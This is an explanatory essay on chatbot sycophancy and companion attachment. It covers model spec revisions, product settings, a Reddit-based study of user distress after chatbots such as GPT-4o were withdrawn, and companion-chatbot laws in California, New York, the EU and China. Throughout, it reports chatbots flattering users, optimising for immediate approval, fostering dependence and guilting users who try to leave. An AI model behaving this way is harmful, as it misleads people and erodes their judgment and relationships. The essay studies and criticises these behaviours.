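OpenAI's Model Spec makes some defaults easier to override than others. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that a chatbot may adjust its tone to cues in the conversation, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when a user explicitly asks. On a natural reading, the chatbot may sound more indignant as the woman grows more indignant, but its opinion of her sister shouldn't change with her mood. OpenAI also committed to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though it left itself to decide which time on the site is beneficial.

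In an October 2025 revision, OpenAI made explicit that its models should support and respect users' relationships with other people. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how the chatbot should relate to teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it adds a default on supporting people's agency and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't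 adopt one because it predicts they would like it.

In its updated Model Spec, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). One example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The chatbot can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. This is a sensible answer to the charge of paternalism, since the user hears the objection and still chooses whether to send the email.

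Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks the new Spec is much like the old one in practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. He also regrets the loss of instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which he considers more than a matter of style.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, is more explicit about reliance. It says Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case depending on Claude for it is fine. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too. The constitution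 also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should not tell even white lies.

A written rule has no effect until training makes a model follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match its Spec. Its clearest published improvement is in replies to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in these sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The estimate doesn't cover conversations about ordinary quarrels or show whether anyone was better off.

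### Settings, reminders and memory

Companies can also change the product around the model. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down. The setting helps people who know what they want, but someone who mistakes flattery for a fair opinion has no reason to look for it, and users who enjoy flattery may turn the warmth up.

OpenAI can reach more people by changing the default. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements. The change applied to people who were signed out or on the free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. OpenAI's note doesn't include a figure for how much less flattering the new version is.

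ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published data on whether people take them or feel better when they do. A reminder also doesn't change what the chatbot says before or after it. Companion apps have set firmer limits. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then ended open-ended chats for them.

Limiting memory is a more promising way to reduce agreement, because a short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. But a chatbot that forgets may give worse advice, and memory made no detectable difference to wellbeing in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The app Chai tried limiting visible chat history to the latest 14 days. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users objected, saying they reread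 and continued old conversations.

A user can ask a chatbot to be more critical. The closest test of this is the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a neutral chatbot left people slightly more satisfied with their social lives than a sycophantic one did. But besides prompting the chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o revise each neutral reply, which an ordinary user can't easily do. Instructions can also lose their effect. In the preliminary work by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users persuaded chatbots to drop their assigned style.

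### When correction goes too far

When people can compare chatbots, they tend to choose the more agreeable one, so a company that removes flattery may lose users to a competitor that keeps it. Users may also trust the company less, because people tend to see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased.

A chatbot can also overcorrect. If the woman says that her sister's cancellation upset her, a reply that immediately defends the sister is no more balanced than one that condemns her, because the chatbot has still been told only one side. People who come to a chatbot because they are lonely may also need to feel heard before they can use advice.

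Developers can remove validation without removing warmth, since the quarrel and political experiments suggest that one-sided content matters more than a sympathetic tone. The change that sacrifices the least is therefore probably to keep the sympathy and add what is missing, such as the other person's possible reasons. Developers would still need to check that users take the addition as help rather than as a lecture.

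### The loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it learned how attached people were to GPT-4o's manner. Users protested, and many described GPT-4o as a friend or companion they had lost. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, because people had found it too formal, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

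GPT-4o remained available for another six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still have been several hundred thousand people.

These users objected to losing more than flattery. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5, but its style was also familiar, and some people depended on the model for their work. An analysis of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, cited by Do and colleagues, found both practical dependence on the model and attachment to it as an irreplaceable companion.

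Do and colleagues listed 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI. They include GPT-4o's removal, the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. They also include the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, since a sudden increase in flattery can unsettle people too. Half of the events had a safety or regulatory motive, so measures meant to protect users were a common cause of disruption.

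For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Classifiers estimated the daily share that expressed anxiety, loneliness and other kinds of distress. In simplified form, the model for each event was

level on a given day = baseline + earlier trend + changes in other forums + jump after the event + change in trend after the event

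The other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, helped separate the effect of the event from whatever else was happening at the time.

| Kind of expression | Jump in odds after an average event | Extra jump when the event cut off part of the relationship | Extra jump when the company gave no help with the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
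| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

A dash means the researchers were not confident enough to say whether the effect was a rise or a fall. The interval for suicidal expression after an average event runs from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. If 1 percent of posts normally expressed suicidal thoughts, an increase of 11.5 percent in the odds would add roughly one such post in every 900.

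Some of the distress seems to pass quickly. After an average event, the odds of stress fell by about 0.4 percent a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the initial jump in around 15 days. That estimate is uncertain, and the data end after two weeks, so they can't show how people were doing months later.

The results describe forums, not individual patients. A controversial change draws upset people to a forum and prompts them to post, which could raise the share of distressed messages even if nobody's health got worse. The classifiers rely on words and short phrases, so they may misread a message saying that a companion had "died". Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only events that had provoked a documented backlash, so the average probably looks worse than it would for typical updates. The figures pool 19 events, so they don't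 estimate how losing GPT-4o affected its users.

Even so, the comparison between events suggests that toning down an existing model to reduce flattery may hurt people less than withdrawing it. The researchers count a change as cutting off part of a relationship if it removes or severely limits something users relied on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, and three of the four updates to an underlying model didn't meet that definition. Changing the personality of a beloved companion could still feel like a loss.

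Companies could also handle withdrawals better. In 22 of the 30 events, they gave users no practical help, such as temporary access to the old version or a way to export conversations, and in 20 they gave no adequate warning. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 with 30 days' notice and o3 with 90, according to Releasebot. On 23 November, the company said it planned to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months after introducing it. People who grow attached to a model's manner can now expect to lose it fairly often, whether or not anyone is trying to make chatbots less flattering.

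### What the law reaches

Most legislation on companion chatbots deals with crises, children and disclosure, and very little covers how a chatbot talks to adults in ordinary conversation.

| Law | Status | Crises, minors and disclosure | Ordinary style |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Suicide protocol, disclosure, extra protection for known minors | No direct rule |
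| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Suicide protocol, repeated disclosure | No direct rule |
| EU AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025, duty to disclose since August 2026 | Disclosure, ban on exploiting vulnerable groups | Only if manipulative and significantly harmful |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Human intervention in crises, protection for minors, disclosure | Limits on designing for dependence and on emotional manipulation |

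California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition could include a general assistant, although the law exempts customer service bots and some others. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and publish it. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

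An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that clause. Another California bill, AB 1064, came closer to addressing sycophancy. It would have kept children away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating their beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which would not have protected adults.

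New York's law applies to adults as well as children. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Operators must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

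A reminder that appears after three hours would reach someone who talks to a companion all night, but not a typical participant in the ChatGPT trial, who chatted for about five minutes a day. It also would not have appeared during the 12 short conversations that slightly lowered people's social satisfaction. Knowing that an adviser is an AI doesn't protect people much from flattery either, since labeling it as an AI made no significant difference to how strongly its approval affected them.

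The EU's AI Act is broader in principle. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, in connection with systems that exploit vulnerable people.

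Applying the ban to default style would still be hard. It could plausibly cover a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, because the technique is recognisable and works against the user's decision to leave. But a chatbot that sympathises a little too readily with everyone is not obviously using a manipulative technique. A drop of 0.2 standard deviations in social satisfaction also may not count as significant harm to any one person, even if it affects millions.

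China's draft rules come closest to regulating the style itself. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, opened them for public comment until late January 2026, and the final wording may differ. The draft would forbid providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or creating addictive dependence. It would also ban emotional manipulation and services that damage users' relationships with other people. Providers would have to watch for signs of excessive dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user talks about suicide.

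These clauses could apply to an adult who is not in crisis. But they focus on what a provider aims for and on fairly strong effects, so a company whose chatbot became too agreeable as a side effect of user ratings might argue that it didn't design the chatbot to be that way. Two of the draft's other provisions are easier to check. They would bar providers from obstructing users who want to leave a conversation and require them to give notice before withdrawing a service.
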